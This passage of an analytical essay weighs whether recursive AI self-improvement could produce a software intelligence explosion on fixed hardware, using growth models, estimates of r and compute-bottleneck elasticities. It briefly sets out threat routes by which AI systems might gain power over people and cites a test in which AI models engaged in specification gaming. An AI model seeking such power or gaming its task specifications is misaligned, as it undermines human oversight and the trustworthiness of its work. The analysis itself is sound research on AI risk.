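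Some improvement cycles take only seconds, such as when an AI rewrites the instructions and tools around a fixed model, but these alone are unlikely to take it far. Training a better model takes months, and developing the next generation of machines for printing chips can take decades. According to the essay, each kind of cycle has some minimum length. Once cycles can get no shorter, if each one still multiplies capability by the same factor, growth becomes exponential, with a constant percentage rate. If that factor keeps rising, growth can stay faster than exponential, but capability still never reaches infinity.

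The pace of the speed explosion that Chalmers describes depends heavily on the minimum length of a cycle. With no minimum, speed doubles after 24 months, then another 12, then 6, and it passes 1,000 times its starting value shortly before month 48. If each cycle must take at least a month, speed reaches that level in month 52. If each must take at least a year, perhaps because it needs new chips, reaching that level takes eleven years.

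A minimum cycle time rules out literal hyperbolic growth, but if that minimum is short, the outcome hardly changes. The essay makes a similar point about danger. If AI sped up research tenfold and the shape of the curve stayed the same, people would still have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

### How much growth the hypothesis needs

The more AI has to improve for a singularity to occur, the more likely a physical limit is to prevent it. Thorstad requires growth to accelerate until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. Chalmers requires superintelligence, but he defines the "core sense" of a singularity as an intelligence explosion through recursive self-improvement, whether or not anything goes to infinity. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that Chalmers's proportionality thesis therefore needs to hold only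 until AI reaches superintelligence. After that, returns could fall to zero without affecting his argument.

Chalmers also concludes only that superintelligence will arrive "absent defeaters", meaning circumstances that stop intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. Bales and colleagues list resource limitations among these defeaters. If that is correct, Thorstad's physical-constraints argument is compatible with Chalmers's conclusion and gives a reason to think that one of Chalmers's exceptions will apply. This reading protects the conclusion, but the conclusion then offers no prediction for a world where resources are limited. Chalmers partly concedes the problem in a footnote, where he says that a resource limit might instead mean that the systems never had the ability.

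In 2025 Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson distinguished a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. The weak version predicts rapid progress once AI can contribute to AI research, without the strong version's demanding assumptions about growth. They consider it nearly as worrying for AI safety as the strong version, but better supported and harder to attack. They also defend the strong version, using their own growth model.

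Bales and colleagues give reasons why the weak version could be nearly as worrying. An AI system might gain power by being vastly more capable than people, but two other routes don't require a machine orders of magnitude more intelligent than a human. A large population of capable systems might gain power by cooperating, or people might hand power to AI systems because the systems are useful.

Thorstad objected to this move in the interview with Into AI Safety. He described the weak hypothesis as the claim that AI will grow, though not necessarily at an accelerating rate, and will reach general intelligence but not surpass humans by orders of magnitude. He said people are free to defend that, but it is "an entirely different claim that needs an entirely different discussion". He accused its proponents, whom he did not name, of using the word "weak" to retreat from what earlier writers had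 said, and added that they cite nobody for their definition.

Thorstad is right about the size of the growth, since Chalmers, like Loosemore and Goertzel, envisioned enormous growth. His claim is weaker if he means that everyone predicted hyperbolic growth, because Chalmers explicitly set aside infinite growth in 2010.

The physical argument is much weaker against the weak version, because a limit would have to lie close to the human level to block it, and none of the headroom estimates puts it there. Even if 5,000 times the hardware made each system only slightly more intelligent, it could run 5,000 times as many copies of a system that was already as good as a human researcher. But a defender who retreats to the weak version can no longer rely on the argument for existential risk that Thorstad attacks, because that argument requires one system to leap far ahead of its rivals, which the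 weak version does not predict.

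## Whether AI can improve without more hardware

Defenders of the singularity hypothesis reply to the physical argument, second, that AI might not need more chips or electricity to improve. Researchers keep finding algorithms that do the same job with less computation. An AI that took over this research could improve itself on the hardware it already had, so limits on chips and energy would not slow an intelligence explosion while it was under way.

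Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examine in detail whether better algorithms could drive an intelligence explosion while the stock of hardware stays roughly fixed. They call this a software intelligence explosion, where "software" covers everything except the hardware, including training methods, data and the tools built around a finished model. Their scenario begins when AI can do all AI research without people. They hold hardware fixed only to see whether software would be enough by itself, not because they expect chip production to stop.

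### The growth model

Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of an AI researcher, which speeds up research. But ideas also get harder to find (Thorstad's second reason), so each improvement takes more work than the last. Doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, so progress speeds up if the next doubling takes less than twice as much research as the previous one, and slows down if it takes more than twice as much.

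In the standard model, A is the level of software, measured so that doubling A lets the same hardware do twice as much research work. Its growth rate is

(dA/dt)/A = kA^(λ − β).

Here λ measures how research output rises with the number of researchers. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers get twice as much done, and if λ is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The ratio r = λ/β is roughly the number of times software doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. Growth accelerates if r is greater than 1.

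If λ = 1 and β = 2/3, then r = 1.5 and each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the one before. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take about 4.4 times as long as the first. If the first takes six months, all ten take a little over two years. With β = 4/3, r is 0.75 and each doubling takes 1.26 times as long as the one before. Ten doublings then take 35 times as long as the first, or more than seventeen years if the first takes six months.

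Progress can be fast for a while even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and software doubles in the first month after AI takes over the research. Software would still improve about thirtyfold within a year, which they think is roughly comparable to the recent pace of AI progress from software and hardware together. That would matter for the weak version of the singularity hypothesis, but it is not the accelerating growth that Thorstad disputes.

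The model also doesn't fully account for gains in intelligence, because A mostly measures how many AI researchers the hardware can run. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the result a labor explosion and treats it as a lower bound, since AI could also spend its research time on becoming more intelligent. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI are less sure whether accounting for intelligence would raise or lower r. Smarter researchers might be worth far more than extra ones, which would raise r. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, and using intelligence as the measure of progress would lower r. They add that infinite copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably achieve little.

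### Estimates of r

Nobody can yet measure r for AI that does all the research, so the estimates come from human research. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) compared how fast algorithms improved in several fields with how fast research effort grew. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson use these estimates to defend the strong version of the singularity hypothesis. Eth and Davidson report the following central values.

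| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Solving logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimization) | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Four of the five are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. For computer vision, the 90 percent range runs from 0.8 to 2.4.

A reader who checked Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's draft against the original tables found that it gave the lower end of that range as 0.082 instead of 0.82, and listed linear programming at 1.51, where the original central estimate was 1.08. Kirk-Giannini corrected the range and explained that they had meant to use a simpler set of estimates from the same source, which depend less on the choice of statistical model. In that set, another of their figures, 1.58, should have been 1.66. None of these corrections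 moves a central estimate across the threshold, but the same field can look barely or clearly explosive depending on the statistical method.

Computer vision is the most relevant field in the table, since modern AI systems rely on the same kind of neural network. But its estimate measures how much computation it takes to train a system, whereas the number of AI systems that can work as researchers depends on how much computation it takes to run one. The difference probably matters little, because OpenAI found that in image recognition, training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15.

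Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates upward. They suggest that improvements made after the main training run could double r, and that new capabilities, which don't show up in measures of efficiency, could double it again. Their best guess for r is then 1 to 4, before they account for fixed hardware. Adjusting upward is reasonable, but the size of the adjustments is mostly a guess.

Ho and Whitfill got a higher central estimate for language models than for computer vision or reinforcement learning when they used published papers to measure research effort. But counting papers about language misses ideas borrowed from other fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses a technique inspired by work in computer vision.

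They therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI's own spending and staff since late 2022. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models tripled each year. If compute counts for two-thirds of research effort, r comes out at about 0.96. This estimate is probably somewhat low, because OpenAI also benefits from outside research, whose inputs have likely grown more slowly than its own.

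### Whether copies count as researchers

The reader who checked the figures made the more basic objection that copies of one AI are not equivalent to a varied group of people. Human researchers differ in their training and ideas, and scientific progress often comes from disagreement. If a company were staffed entirely by copies of one engineer, they would all have the same blind spots.

Kirk-Giannini replied that hiring has diminishing returns too. A company that keeps hiring has to accept weaker candidates, while copies of an excellent researcher would all be excellent. The copies could also study different subjects and come up with different ideas. The reader agreed that a few copies would increase output roughly in proportion to their number, but expected returns to fall as more were added.

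In the model, this objection concerns λ. Human researchers also duplicate each other's work, and the historical estimates of r already reflect that, so the objection matters only if AI copies duplicate more work than people do. The extra duplication wouldn't have to be enormous. With β = 2/3, lowering λ from 1 to 0.6 reduces r from 1.5 to 0.9, which is too low to sustain the explosion.

### Experiments need compute

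Physical limits still matter because researchers have to train models to find out which ideas work, and training takes chips and electricity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several ways a shortage of compute could hold back progress. Companies need compute to run experiments, to run the AI systems that do research, and to train the next model. If the hardware is fixed, running more of these AI researchers leaves less compute for experiments and training.

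All the historical estimates of r come from periods when computing power was growing. If the extra chips produced some of the gains that the estimates credit to researchers, r on fixed hardware is lower. Eth and Davidson reduce their best guess from 1–4 to 0.5–2, and give a software intelligence explosion a 30 to 60 percent chance if hardware stays fixed and people do not intervene. Ho and Whitfill argue for a bigger cut. They estimate that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute, and infer that adding only labor would yield about a third of the benefit of adding both. Dividing r by three puts all their estimates below 1 and would turn Eth and Davidson's original range into roughly 0.3 to 1.3, where an explosion is possible only near the top.

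Even this correction assumes that extra labor always helps to some extent. Whether it does depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, compute and labor are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input sets a ceiling. Suppose compute K and labor L count equally and the elasticity is 0.5. Research effort is then

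F = 2KL / (K + L).

With K and L both at 1, F is 1. Ten times the labor raises it to 1.8, a thousand times raises it to just under 2, and no amount of labor raises it above 2. The limit is much higher if the elasticity is closer to 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 1,000 times the labor | With 1,000,000 times the labor | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
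| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | unlimited |
| 2 | 266 | 250,000 | unlimited |

An explosion requires the pace of progress to keep rising, so a large one-time increase in research effort is not enough. At an elasticity of 0.83, once labor has grown a thousandfold, doubling it again adds only about 14 percent to research effort. Unless the difficulty of finding new ideas rises very slowly, the next doubling of software will take longer than the last.

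Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers in AI research. They studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by shifting strongly toward compute, the two inputs are probably substitutes. Measuring compute directly, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58. When they assumed instead that useful experiments have to grow with the leading models, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

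These estimates are too fragile to settle much. They rest on 27 observations, one per company per year, and a different way of pricing compute lowers the higher figure to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. Whitfill and Wu also lacked data on how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training. As they acknowledge, this assumption holds constant the number of experiments at the largest possible scale, which could make the lower estimate badly wrong.

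Whitfill and Wu's theoretical work is more useful. They show that if the elasticity is below 1 and compute is fixed, a software intelligence explosion can happen only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case human researchers could have caused one without AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

### Whether small experiments are enough

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson argues that compute limits software progress less than it appears to. Economists' estimates for other industries imply elasticities of roughly 0.45 to 0.87. But these estimates typically come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. Davidson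 thinks an unlimited supply of superb researchers could speed up software progress more than tenfold by designing better experiments and stopping unpromising ones early. He therefore puts the elasticity between about 0.83 and 1.

His strongest argument is that research needs experiments, and better algorithms reduce the computing power each one takes. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Labor and experiments then grow together, so the ceilings in the table no longer apply.

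Skeptics can answer that experiments on small, old models stop being informative. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the latest training runs, greater efficiency doesn't allow more of them, because companies use the same gains to train more capable models. Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the previous decade. If a shortage of these experiments limited software progress, that progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

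This is good evidence against the most pessimistic view, in which only the largest experiments count. It is weaker evidence about progress on fixed hardware, because researchers' compute for smaller experiments grew rapidly throughout that decade. Davidson himself gives only a 10 to 40 percent chance that software improvements on fixed hardware could, within a year, match the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

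### Evidence from 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent staff to work at the AI company Anthropic for eleven weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI help accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these conclusions.

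The finding supports the first step of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps people build better AI. It does not show that the process would continue on fixed hardware. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. But Anthropic's compute was still growing quickly, and both the old and new pace may have depended on that growth.

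The speed-up is also too small to show whether the bottleneck is tight or loose. If AI help accounts for 80 percent of the increase to 1.9 times, it alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times. That is possible even with an elasticity of 0.5, which limits the speed-up to 2 times.

AI can save researchers a lot of time without coming up with the most important ideas. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes a model doing a substantial piece of AI development from a fairly vague request. According to the same article, Anthropic said in June 2026 that no AI could yet design its own successor without human help. It said its model Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction.

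*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a limit on research capacity when some tasks still need people, even with unlimited compute. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and AI can do half of them, capacity can reach at most four times what people achieve alone, or a hundred times if AI can do nine-tenths. Partial automation could therefore greatly speed up research, but adding AI researchers could not keep accelerating it indefinitely.

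Small tests can hold hardware fixed. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* tested three AI models on reducing the time needed to train an image classifier to 94 percent accuracy on a single chip. But such experiments use very little compute, so they can't show whether a compute shortage would hold back research on the largest models.

Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and measuring how much each group improves the software. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Fully testing this would require a training run as large as those behind the leading models, which few organizations can afford.
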